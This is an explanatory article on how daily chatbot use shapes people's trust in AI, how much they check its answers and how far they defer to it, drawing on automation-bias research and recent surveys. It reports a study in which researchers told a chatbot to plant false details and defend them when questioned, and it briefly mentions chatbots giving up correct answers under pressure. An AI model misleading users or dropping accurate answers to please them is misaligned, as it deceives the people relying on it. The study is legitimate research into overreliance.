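# How closeness to AI changes trust, checking and deference

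## What closeness, trust and deference mean

Many people now use AI chatbots daily, and researchers study how this regular contact changes how far people trust the replies, how often they check them, and whether they still ask anyone else. Much of the evidence on chatbots dates from 2025 and 2026, but the concepts come from older work on autopilots and factory automation, on robots, and on how people take advice from one another.

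Suppose an office administrator starts using a chatbot to answer colleagues' questions about the company's leave rules. In the first week she checks every reply against the rulebook and finds that they agree. By the second month she checks only when a reply looks odd, and by the third she has stopped checking without ever deciding to. Whether this is a mistake depends on how often the chatbot is wrong, how much a wrong reply could harm a colleague, and whether anything else would reveal the error. People would ordinarily say she now "trusts" the chatbot, but that word covers several things that researchers distinguish.

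### Three kinds of closeness

Closeness is how near an AI system is to a person's life. It comes in three forms, and a system can have any one of them without the others. Physical presence means that the system has a body in the same space as the person, like a delivery robot in a hospital corridor. Conversational closeness is how much the system's output resembles a person's talk, for example by taking turns, using a warm tone or a voice, or recalling details from last week's conversation. Repeated use is how often, and over how long, the person has used the system. The administrator's chatbot has no body and is only mildly friendly, but she uses it twenty times a day. A robot vacuum cleaner is physically present in its owner's home but doesn't hold conversations.

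There is no reason to assume that the three act on people in the same way. Users confided in ELIZA, a text program of the 1960s with no body and very little ability, so conversation can do something by itself. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, managed to pull conversation and repetition apart. These researchers, at the AI developer Google DeepMind, had 992 people talk with a language model about their personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For some participants the model received summaries of the earlier sessions, so that its replies could refer back to them. For others nothing carried over. Participants felt closer to the model as the days went by, and the feeling grew about as fast without the memory as with it. (That feeling is a response to the system, which the researchers measured with a questionnaire. It should not be confused with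 closeness in the sense defined above.)

### How common daily use is

Repeated use is the form of closeness that pollsters can most easily count. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. It found that 49% use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, though Pew changed its question in between, so the size of the rise is approximate. In the 2026 survey, 24% of adults use a chatbot daily: 8% about once a day, 12% several times a day and 4% almost constantly. A companion page, *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026), puts daily use at 31% among adults under 30, 34% among those aged 30 to 49, 19% among those aged 50 to 64 and 7% among those 65 and older.

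The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) collected 30,698 usable survey responses between November 2025 and March 2026. About 59% of adults had used generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request, in the previous three months. Among users who answered online, 35% used it at least daily, which is about 21% of all UK adults. Verian's *Nearly seven in ten Britons use AI for at least one purpose*, a poll of 1,427 adults in Great Britain in December 2025, also reports 21%.

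Other pollsters get quite different numbers. Deloitte's *Digital Consumer Trends*, a survey of 4,156 UK consumers in May 2026, puts daily use at only 10%, but Deloitte asked about standalone generative AI apps rather than AI in general. In the United States, polling by the research organisation Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos, reported in Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months*, found that the share of adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. The March figure is a third of what Pew had found a few weeks earlier. Most of that gap probably comes from differences in the questions, so the rise within Epoch AI's own series is more reliable than any comparison between pollsters. Between one in ten and one in four adults in these two countries use AI daily, and the share is growing.

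Fewer people have the other forms of closeness. In Pew's sample, 10% use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. DSIT found that 14% of UK adults had recently used robotic technology, which includes robot vacuums and self-driving features. The companionship figures may understate conversational closeness, because people do not always notice it. *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, summarises long-running interviews with about twenty people, some of whom appeared to deal with AI as if it were a person, often unconsciously. The sample is too small to show how common that is.

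### Trust and reliance

The standard definition of trust in this field comes from Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation*, published in *Human Factors*. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable, meaning they have something to lose. The agent can be a machine or another person.

Lee and See define trust as an attitude. Other scholars had defined it as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or even as the act of doing so. Lee and See order these definitions using a framework from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Reliance, meaning the use or following of a system's output, is a behaviour in this framework.

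People can therefore trust a system without relying on it, or rely on a system they doubt. Lee and See describe operators who trust an automated system and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, or who find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect whether trust leads to use. A person who is sure of her own judgement may trust a system and still do the job herself. But someone under a deadline may use an answer she doubts because she has nothing better. Some respondents to Verian's poll may have done this. About one adult in five used AI tools for legal, financial or personal advice, and 60% of that group were concerned about the accuracy of the results, but the poll doesn't show how many acted on answers they doubted.

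Every study of this subject should be read with attention to what it measured. Participants who report more trust on a questionnaire have not necessarily checked less. A company's usage logs may show that people accept nearly everything a system offers, but not whether they do so from confidence, hurry or indifference.

Lee and See also distinguished three grounds on which people trust a machine: its performance, meaning what it has done so far and how reliably; its process, meaning how it works and whether that suits the task; and its purpose, meaning why its designers built it. Trust based on purpose corresponds to faith in another person's goodwill. The administrator's first week gave her evidence about performance on one kind of question. A friendly tone adds no such evidence but could plausibly strengthen an impression of goodwill, which is one way conversational closeness might raise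 trust without any change in accuracy.

### When reliance is good and when it is bad

Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how reliable the system is. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's abilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. As an example of distrust, they cite paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the possible benefit. Overtrust is easy to find among chatbot users. In Deloitte's survey, 26% of generative AI users had asked for health advice, and 38% of those believed the information is always factually accurate.

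A person can have about the right amount of trust overall and still trust the wrong things, so Lee and See add two further measures. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between more and less capable systems. Specificity is how closely that trust is tied to particular functions and particular moments. Suppose the administrator's chatbot quotes the leave rules well but often miscounts the days a colleague has left. If her trust were highly specific, she would accept the quotations and recount the days herself. She would also start checking the quotations again when the company revised its rules, because her good experience was with the old ones.

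Overreliance is following a system's output when it is wrong. *Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022), a Microsoft review of about 60 papers, uses the word in the same sense. Overreliance is hard to measure because the reliance rate, the share of outputs a person follows, doesn't show how many of those outputs were wrong.

For example, a chatbot answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. Ana and Ben each follow 90 of its answers and reject ten. Ana rejects the ten wrong answers, while Ben rejects ten right answers and follows all the wrong ones. Carla follows all 100.

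| | Follows a right answer | Follows a wrong answer | Rejects a right answer | Rejects a wrong answer | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Ben | 80 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 80 |
| Carla | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 90 |

Ana and Ben both have a reliance rate of 90%, equal to the chatbot's accuracy, so both look perfectly calibrated by that measure alone. But Ana ends with every question right and Ben with 80, ten fewer than Carla, who gave the matter no thought. The three differ in which answers they rejected. To measure this, researchers need to know in advance which outputs are wrong, so they usually plant some errors and count how many people follow them. They also need to count the share of right answers that people reject, because a warning label that makes everyone more suspicious will reduce overreliance but may leave users no better off if they also reject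 right answers.

### Scrutiny, deference and human grounding

Scrutiny, or checking, is whatever a person does to test an output before accepting it, such as opening the rulebook, redoing a sum or asking a colleague. Checking takes time, and it catches fewer errors as the system improves. If each check takes the administrator three minutes, 100 checks take her five hours. When ten answers in 100 are wrong, she spends half an hour for every error she catches. When only one is wrong, she spends all five hours to catch it. Some decline in checking is therefore sensible, at least where errors do little harm. Psychologists reserve the term automation complacency for watching an automated system less closely than its real failure rate and the stakes call for, and automation bias for favouring its recommendation over other evidence, including what one can see for oneself.

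Deference is letting the system's judgement replace one's own on a question one could have judged. A traveller who uses a machine translation from a language she cannot read relies on the system but does not defer to it, because she had no judgement of her own to give up. The administrator does defer, since she can read the rulebook and judge for herself. People routinely defer to doctors, maps and better-informed friends, and much of that deference is wise. Deferring to a system goes wrong when its judgement is worse than the person's own, or when the person can no longer tell whether it is.

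Judging whether deference is sound requires facts about the system and about what may be called the person's human grounding, the checks on their beliefs that come from other people, direct evidence and their own skill. At the start, the administrator has the rulebook, a colleague in personnel who can correct her, and a reasonably good knowledge of the rules. If she stops using the rulebook but keeps the other checks, she may still notice a wrong reply or receive a complaint about it. If her colleagues also start asking the chatbot and her own memory of the rules fades, not checking becomes riskier even though the chatbot is as accurate as before.

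### How researchers test these things

Surveys can show that heavy users trust AI more than light users do, but not that use produced the trust, since people who already trusted AI may have used it more. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign participants to different conditions, so the groups differ at the start only by chance. If they later differ by more than chance is likely to produce, the condition probably caused the difference.

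The study by Akbulut and colleagues randomized only what personal information the model had: none, summaries of earlier sessions, or a profile drawn from a questionnaire. The comparison between those groups is strong evidence. The growth in felt closeness over five days is weaker evidence, because the study had no comparison group that stayed away from the model. Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, 108 did not finish all five, and some of them may have been growing less close to the model.

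Researchers preregister a study by filing a public plan, before they see the data, of what they will measure and how they will analyse it. Readers can then tell which tests the team chose beforehand and which it added later. This matters because a result usually counts as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time, so a team that tests twenty outcomes with no real effects should expect about one to be significant.

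The DeepMind trial contains both sorts. At the end, participants had to suggest plausible new uses for a household item, believing that part of their bonus depended on it, while an AI offered suggestions, some of them impossible. The preregistered measure of overreliance was the number of impossible suggestions people accepted, and neither form of personalisation changed it. Participants whose model had a memory accepted somewhat more of the plausible suggestions than the group without personalisation, but accepting a plausible suggestion is not an error. That comparison was also exploratory and not corrected for the number of tests, so the result would need testing in a further trial.

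An effect size expresses how big a difference is, which statistical significance does not. The common measure, Cohen's d, divides the difference between two groups or times by the spread of the scores. If two groups differ by half a point on a scale where individual scores typically lie about one point from the average, d is 0.5. By convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. In the household-item task, d was at most 0.07 for impossible suggestions and 0.17 for the plausible ones that the memory group accepted. Felt closeness, rated daily, rose by a d of 0.19 with each session, but here the researchers divided by the spread left over after allowing for each person's usual level. That spread is narrower than the full spread between people and yields a larger d, so the figure is not comparable with a d of 0.19 from a study that used the full spread.

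Effect size also matters when interpreting a finding of no difference. Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 people in each group, enough to detect an effect of 0.30 at least nine times in ten, and finished with about 330. Their null result on impossible suggestions is good evidence against a large effect of memory on overreliance, but much weaker evidence against an effect of 0.1.

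## Why people stop checking a machine that is usually right

Long before chatbots, pilots and process operators gradually stopped checking their machines, and psychologists who studied them ran the first careful experiments on the subject. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the underlying difficulty in 1983. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) summarise her point in *The ironies of 'human factors'*. A company automates a job because the machine does it more reliably or more cheaply than the operator, then asks the same operator to make sure the machine works. As the machine improves, the operator has fewer faults to find and less reason to keep looking.

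### Missing a problem and following a bad answer

When a person checks too little, a machine's mistakes can lead to two kinds of error. An omission error is a failure to act on a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Suppose the administrator's chatbot also screens leave requests and flags those that break the rules. It doesn't flag a request for more days than a colleague has left, and the administrator approves it, although the colleague's balance is on the same form. A commission error is following the machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. The chatbot's reply lists eight remaining days for a colleague, the payroll sheet on the administrator's desk shows three, and she uses the chatbot's figure.

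Automation complacency is a lapse in watching, so it leads most directly to omissions, while automation bias can lead to both omissions and wrong actions. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues define the bias as using the machine's cues as a shortcut instead of looking for information and thinking it through. On this definition, the administrator makes the same mistake whether she treats the chatbot's silence as evidence that nothing is wrong or its reply as evidence that the payroll sheet is wrong.

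### The founding experiments

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they had to catch the malfunctions it missed. For some participants, the share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed low or stayed high, while for others it switched between low and high every ten minutes.

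After about 20 minutes, people using an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people using one whose reliability alternated. When monitoring was their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability changed. So the failures were not too hard to see, but people missed them when they had other work to do and no reason to expect a change. Some of the constant routines caught only a low share of malfunctions, which suggests that predictability matters as well as a good record.

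Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick went on to study both omission and commission errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes their experiment, in which 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator. Half had a computer aid that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions, and half had only the flight instruments. The aid was very reliable but not perfect. The instruments were always right, and both groups could read them. Students with the aid missed events that it failed to announce, and carried out recommendations that contradicted the instruments and their training. They did much worse on both kinds of event than the students who had only the instruments.

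Because both groups faced the same events, Skitka could separate the effect of the aid from ordinary inattention. In her project summary, *Automation*, she concluded that people would not have made at least the omission errors without the aid. She also reported that the aid modestly improved performance on all the events where it did not fail. Whether an aid helps overall therefore depends on how often it fails. For example, if an aid raises people's success rate by 2 percentage points on the events it handles correctly and lowers it by 38 points on the events it gets wrong, it does more harm than good once it fails on more than one event in 20.

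Mosier and colleagues ran flight scenarios with professional pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, whose instruments appear on computer screens, because students in a simulator have little experience and little at stake. The pilots made both kinds of error. Telling some of them that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they already felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this link only when they looked back through the results, and it may only mean that more careful pilots also feel more accountable. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signs that had never appeared. Someone who misremembers like this will sincerely report having checked, so there is reason to be wary of studies that only ask people how carefully they work.

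These experiments compared people who had an aid with people who had none, so they can't show whether a human assistant would have had the same effect. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* describes three studies by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc in which participants assessed teachers with the help of a numeric prediction. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the human expert in any of the studies, and in the third, whose participants were civil servants, they were less likely to. Deciding whether to accept one piece of advice is different from watching instruments for half an hour. Still, the results are a reason to doubt Skitka's stronger claim that the bias is unique to automation, and a pilot with a sharp-eyed human lookout might also stop scanning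 the instruments.

### An explanation based on attention

For years, researchers studied complacency mainly in people who monitor automated systems, and automation bias mainly in people who use decision aids. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed both bodies of work in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that the two overlap and that attention plays the central part in both.

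How readily a person relaxes their monitoring depends on the person, including their attitude to technology; on the machine, including how reliable and consistent it is; and on the situation, above all how much other work there is. When the work piles up, the person has to take attention away from something. They lose the least by taking it from whatever the machine is already monitoring, because nothing usually happens there. In the 1993 experiment, the aircraft systems had an automated monitor and the steering did not, so the participants concentrated on the steering.

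People can withdraw their attention in two ways. They may stop looking at the underlying information, as the administrator does when she no longer opens the rulebook, or they may look and take nothing in. In later experiments with simulated process control, people who followed a wrong recommendation showed both patterns. Some had not cross-checked it fully. Others had the contradicting information in front of them and either explained it away or didn't register it. Requiring people to open the evidence before they approve a recommendation would address only the incomplete cross-checking.

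When a person skips a check and the machine is right, they suffer no harm and become slightly more willing to skip the next one. They become less willing if the machine is wrong and they find out. Because a reliable machine is rarely wrong, a person can become much less attentive before they discover an error. An omission or commission error happens when the machine fails while the person isn't paying attention. This combination can cause serious harm even if machine failures and lapses of attention are both uncommon.

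Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not cure it. This fits the account, since more practice with a working machine means more occasions when not checking did no harm. Expertise gives people a better chance of recognising a wrong answer, but only if they are paying attention to it. The two researchers found that automation bias is also hard to prevent by telling people to verify, and that it can affect teams as well as individuals. There is better evidence for training in which the machine fails, so that people learn what a failure looks like.

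Medical studies support the claim about experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that an AI product had suggested a category for each image on the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

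| Readers | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still less than half the time. The figures don't carry over directly to a clinic, because users would soon lose confidence in a product that erred on 12 images in 40. The drop in accuracy is also measured against readers' results with right advice, so it includes any help the right suggestions gave. Comparing wrong advice with no advice would isolate the harm.

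In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed 74 papers from a search of 13,821. They made that comparison by pooling a handful of healthcare studies of clinicians with and without a computer's advice. Wrong advice raised the relative risk of a wrong decision by 26%. If clinicians working alone would get 20 cases in 100 wrong, the same clinicians with wrong advice in every case would get about 25 wrong. The effect is much smaller than the mammogram experiment would suggest, and Goddard and colleagues also note that most research finds better overall performance with these systems than without them.

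Three of the four studies behind the 26% gave clinicians a single task. That doesn't fit well with a simple version of the attentional account, in which people neglect a machine only because other work competes for their attention. The 1993 participants, by contrast, monitored very well when they had nothing else to do. The difference may lie in the job. An operator only has to notice a malfunction the machine missed, whereas a clinician given a wrong recommendation has to reject an answer already on the screen, which isn't much easier without other work. Competing work seems to matter a good deal for omissions and less for commissions.

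Most of this evidence concerns older systems that raised alarms or offered a diagnosis from a fixed list. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds evidence of automation bias in newer AI-assisted work, including medical diagnosis. The size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people must answer for the result. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which physicians with a state-of-the-art language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnostic reasoning.

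### When it pays to check

A person who checks everything wastes time, and one who checks nothing will eventually regret it. The benefit of a check can be compared with its cost. Checking pays when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the machine's answer is wrong, d is the chance that a check catches the error if there is one, L is the loss from an uncaught error, and c is the cost of the check. The chance that a check will catch an error is pd, and the average loss it prevents is pdL.

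Suppose the administrator takes two minutes to check a reply and catches eight out of ten errors. If a wrong answer gets through, someone spends an hour sorting it out.

| Error rate (p) | Loss from an uncaught error (L) | Average saving per check | Cost of the check (c) | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 minutes | 4.8 minutes | 2 minutes | Yes |
| 1% | 60 minutes | 0.48 minutes | 2 minutes | No |
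| 1% | 600 minutes | 4.8 minutes | 2 minutes | Yes |

At an error rate of 10%, checking a reply saves more than twice the time it takes. If the chatbot improves until one reply in 100 is wrong, checking takes about four times as long as it saves, and she is right to stop. At that same error rate, she should still check a reply about something where a mistake wastes ten hours, such as a colleague's parental leave. The error rate above which checking saves time is about 4.2% when a mistake wastes an hour and about 0.42% when it wastes ten.

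The administrator doesn't know p. She can estimate it only from experience, which takes a long time with a good machine. If a check takes two minutes and a missed error loses an hour, checking saves time on average when more than one check in 30 finds an error. She might therefore feel safe skipping checks after 30 that found nothing. But even if one check in 30 finds an error in the long run, she has a 36% chance of finding none in her first 30. The chance of finding none drops below 5% only at 89 checks.

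At twenty questions a day, she made about 100 checks in her first week and found no errors. That is just enough evidence to justify relaxing on ordinary questions, but far too little for questions where a mistake would waste ten hours. Checking those is worthwhile if even one check in 300 finds an error, and she would need about 900 clean checks to rule out that error rate with the same confidence. People who generalise from an easy run of questions to a high-stakes one therefore do so on very little evidence, without feeling that they have taken a risk.

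How well someone checks matters as much as whether they check. If the administrator is distracted and catches only three errors in ten, at an error rate of 10% her two-minute check saves only 1.8 minutes on average. She would do better to check properly or not at all. A careless check can also do harm that the formula leaves out, because colleagues who know she "checked" the reply may not look at it themselves.

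Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on whose time and losses count. The administrator spends the two minutes checking, but a colleague who books a holiday based on a wrong balance bears much of the loss. If the administrator considers only her own time, she will check less than the office as a whole would want.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment that bears on c, in which 2,784 participants labelled data with the help of suggestions marked as AI, some of them wrong. People were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, as the rule would predict. They were also less likely to correct it when they viewed AI more favourably, which fits the rule only if their attitude stood in for an estimate of p. The experiment measured whether people corrected the suggestion, so some of them may have noticed an error but left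 it because fixing it was tedious. They would then have checked well enough but still relied on a wrong answer.

### Whether complacency is real

If it is sometimes right not to check, a missed failure in an experiment doesn't by itself prove that anyone was careless. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made this point in 2000, in *Attention and complacency*. An operator with several things to watch can't look at all of them at once. The best they can do is decide how often to check each one based on how often it fails and how much harm a miss would do, and they will still miss failures that happen between checks. Moray and Inagaki argued that researchers can call a person complacent only if they have worked out the optimal rate of checking and shown that the person checks less often than that.

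If 1% of 1,000 replies are wrong and each missed error wastes an hour, the administrator would spend about 33 hours checking them all to save eight. She is therefore right not to check, even though all ten wrong answers get through. An observer who counted only the misses would call her complacent. That would be fair if each missed error wasted ten hours, because the same 33 hours of checking would then save 80.

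Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, objected to the concept of complacency itself. It is their main example of a "folk model", an everyday explanation that researchers have adopted as if it were scientific. First, they argue, a folk model replaces one label with another when it should break a large idea into parts that researchers can measure. If an investigator attributes a pilot's missed failure to complacency, and the only evidence of complacency is the miss, the investigator has explained nothing. Second, nobody can refute such an explanation, because every miss seems to confirm it. Third, people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover. Dekker and Hollnagel recommend that researchers spend less effort inferring states of mind and more describing what people do.

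The way researchers use the terms gives some support to the first charge. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, a 2015 paper by Wickens and colleagues, uses missing advice to test complacency and wrong advice to test automation bias. Mosier and colleagues count both omissions and commissions as automation bias. A researcher could therefore record the same missed event as either complacency or automation bias.

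The label can also misdirect blame. In their later paper, Hollnagel and Dekker discuss the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX accidents. The aircraft had software that could push the nose down, and neither pilots nor airlines knew it existed. An investigator who asked only whether the crews had monitored their automation closely enough would miss that nobody had told them what to monitor. Hollnagel and Dekker also object more broadly that the field treats people as the unreliable part of a system, when people's ability to adapt often keeps the system working.

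Parasuraman and Manzey answered both objections by tying complacency to things that others can observe. A person counts as complacent only if they monitor an automated system less often than some stated standard and perform worse as a result, for instance by missing a failure. A researcher who names the standard can be proved wrong. In 2008, Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens similarly defended trust, workload and other concepts that Dekker and his colleagues had criticised, arguing that these concepts lead to predictions that experiments can contradict. The 1993 experiment, for example, could have shown that people detected failures equally well whether or not the routine's reliability was constant.

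Moray and Inagaki's point is harder to answer with that experiment alone. People with the alternating routine caught more failures under the same workload, so people with the constant routine apparently had attention to spare. But the best rate of checking may differ between a constant routine and a changeable one, and closer monitoring may have made participants worse at steering or managing fuel. Judging them fairly would require a standard for how much checking the task needed.

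In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) measured how thoroughly people check an automated aid. Participants supervised a simulated life-support system with the help of an aid that diagnosed faults. They had to click to see any reading, such as a tank level or a flow rate, so the researchers knew what each person had looked at. The researchers also knew which readings a person needed to confirm or reject each diagnosis, and they defined complacency as the gap between those and the readings the person checked. On average, participants checked less than the task required, though people who had seen the aid fail during training came closer to checking enough. Some participants then followed a wrong diagnosis.

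This design provides the required standard, and it measures what people do, as Dekker and Hollnagel had asked. It doesn't fully satisfy Moray and Inagaki, because it expects people to look at every reading needed for certainty, and the cost rule shows that such complete verification is sometimes a waste. A participant who skipped a reading because the aid had always been right so far, in a simulation where nobody could be hurt, may have judged correctly that the check wasn't worth making. To show that people check too little in the economic sense, researchers would have to attach a known price to each check and a known loss to each error, and few have done so.

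The two sides therefore disagree less than they first appear to. Experiments have repeatedly shown that people with an aid miss failures that people without it catch, and the critics can accept this. The inference that those people were careless is weaker. It is well founded when the stakes are high and checking is easy, as with a pilot who could have glanced at an instrument, but doubtful when errors do little harm and the machine has a long record of being right. Whether the administrator's chatbot habit counts as complacency can only be judged one question at a time.

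### What reduced checking looks like with a chatbot

It is harder to observe people checking a chatbot's answers than checking a gauge. A user may ask several questions, read part of each reply, edit the text and search elsewhere, and the final product shows little of this. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of overreliance in people's mouse and keyboard use.

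The researchers recruited 77 people from two universities, with an average age of 22, for three tasks with a chatbot built on the language model GPT-4. Participants ranked 15 items by their importance for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. They had 15 minutes per task and could use a search engine. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to include plausible errors: a wrong ranking of the survival items, 11 altered facts about the article, and 20 false details about Copenhagen, such as incorrect admission prices. The chatbot would also defend its errors if questioned.

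For the article and the trip, a participant's overreliance score was the share of planted errors left in their finished work. For the ranking task, it was how much worse they did with the chatbot than without it, measured against an expert ranking. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting, switches between windows and pauses of more than three seconds. The researchers cut each session into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar stretches. They then looked at which groups came mostly from people with high or low scores, and found five patterns.

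| What people did | Task | High overreliance | Low overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Trip | Five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | One to three times a minute, sometimes editing the pasted text |
| Reading the task first | Article, trip | Pattern absent | Scrolled through the task page before turning to the chatbot |
| Going back to the chatbot | Ranking | Looked again for each item, switching windows three or four times in ten seconds | Read the reply once, then ranked the items alone |
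| Finding their place in the text | Article | Scrolled roughly to prominent parts and pasted long passages at the end | Clicked into specific places, typed and deleted |
| Hesitating before a question | Ranking | Paused for a long time, asked the chatbot, then accepted its answer | No matching pattern |

Someone who reads the task before seeing the chatbot's answer has some idea of what a good answer would contain. One participant with low overreliance had "a rough outline" in mind and judged the replies against it. Reading the task first raises d, the chance that a check catches an error, and takes very little effort.

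The people who hesitated before asking the chatbot apparently had doubts, and acting on doubt usually counts as checking. But they took their doubts to the same chatbot that was making the errors, and it gave them convincing reasons for the wrong ranking. Asking the same system again is a check with a d close to zero if the system defends its mistakes, and it may leave the user more confident than before. Liu and colleagues had told the chatbot to be stubborn. An ordinary chatbot might sometimes admit an error when pressed, but it might also abandon a correct answer.

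These results are best read as leads for further work. The patterns come from one session of about an hour and a half with mostly young participants, and each appeared in only one or two of the tasks. Frequent copying was a reliable sign of overreliance in the trip task but not in the others. The researchers began with 154 groups of similar behaviour, kept the 54 that met their tests of consistency, and found clearly high or low overreliance in 18 of those. They interpreted the groups themselves, with the help of participants' accounts of their strategies. The link between copying and overreliance is also a correlation. People who found a task difficult may have both copied more and been less able to spot mistakes, in which case copying less would not have helped them.

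The study's log can't show how closely a person reads. A long pause may be careful thought or a glance at a phone, and a participant who pasted a paragraph may have read every word first. The researchers also couldn't tell a careless participant from one who had decided that checking wasn't worth the time. They made the task hard enough that people would need the chatbot to finish, so every check used time that participants were short of. Participants received $25 and were warned that they might get less if they didn't take the work seriously, but they lost nothing by getting the price of a Copenhagen museum wrong. Some of what the researchers counted as overreliance may have been a reasonable use of 15 minutes, though the same behavior would not be reasonable for someone about to buy the tickets.

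## What repeated use does to trust and checking

Most people in the experiments on complacency used their machine for an hour or two, while the administrator has used her chatbot for months. In that time she has gathered evidence about how often it is right, and she has also got used to it. Since the early 1990s, researchers have modelled how evidence changes trust. Data on people who use an AI system every day are more recent and more limited.

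### How trust builds and breaks

Bonnie Muir based her account of trust in machines on a 1985 proposal by the psychologist John Rempel and colleagues that trust in a close relationship develops in stages. A person first looks for predictability, meaning consistent behaviour. They then judge whether the partner is dependable as a person, not only in particular acts. The last stage is faith, the belief that the partner will behave well in situations that haven't come up yet. Muir expected operators to go through the same stages with a machine. On her account, the administrator would first notice that the chatbot answers the same question the same way, then conclude that it is reliable on leave rules in general, and only later trust it on a kind of question she has never asked.

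Muir and Neville Moray tested this in 1996 with people who ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. They predicted that predictability would matter most at first, then dependability, then faith. Their results suggested the opposite order, according to *Revisiting Trust in Machines*. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated the experiment with undergraduates and found that dependability, not faith, best predicted overall trust. The three stages are still a useful list of what trust can rest on, but their order is unsettled. Trust in a chatbot could plausibly start with faith, because a new user has no record of its behaviour to go on.

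Muir also tried to write trust as an equation combining three expectations: that the world will keep behaving in a regular way, that the machine is competent, and that it (or whoever is behind it) will put the user's interests first. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, point out that simply adding these up may be wrong. In a simple sum, enough competence makes up for doubtful motives. Muir therefore proposed a hypothetical version in which the expectations also multiply one another, so that competence can count for little when the user suspects the machine's purpose.

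The best-known mathematical model came from John Lee and Moray in 1992, and they based it on ratings collected over time. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, describe the experiment. Participants controlled two pumps and a heater in a simulated pasteurisation plant and could run each by hand or leave it on automatic. They completed 10 practice trials and 50 experimental ones over three days, and after each trial they rated their trust on a ten-point scale. The researchers made a pump fail on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pumps worked and dropped sharply after each fault. Lee and Moray fitted this equation:

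T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T(t), T(t−1) | Trust after the current trial and after the one before |
| P(t), P(t−1) | The plant's performance on each of those trials, measured as output divided by input |
| F(t), F(t−1) | Whether a fault occurred on each of those trials |
| A₁, A₂ | How heavily performance and faults weigh on trust |
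| φ₁ | How much of the previous trial's trust carries over |
| φ₂, φ₃ | How much the previous trial's performance and faults still count |
| a(t) | Random variation |

Because of φ₁, a fault still lowers trust after the plant has recovered. With invented values of φ₁ = 0.7, A₂ = −2 and φ₃ = 0, a single fault lowers the rating by 2 points. One trial later, trust is still 1.4 points below where it would have been, and four trials later it is about half a point below. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a thesis that used the same kind of simulated plant, found that the effect of a fault on operators' ratings spread over several trials.

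In later work, Lee and Moray found that operators tended to leave a control on automatic when they trusted it more than their own skill, and to take over when they trusted their own skill more. A person can therefore hand a job to a machine she trusts only a little, if she trusts herself even less.

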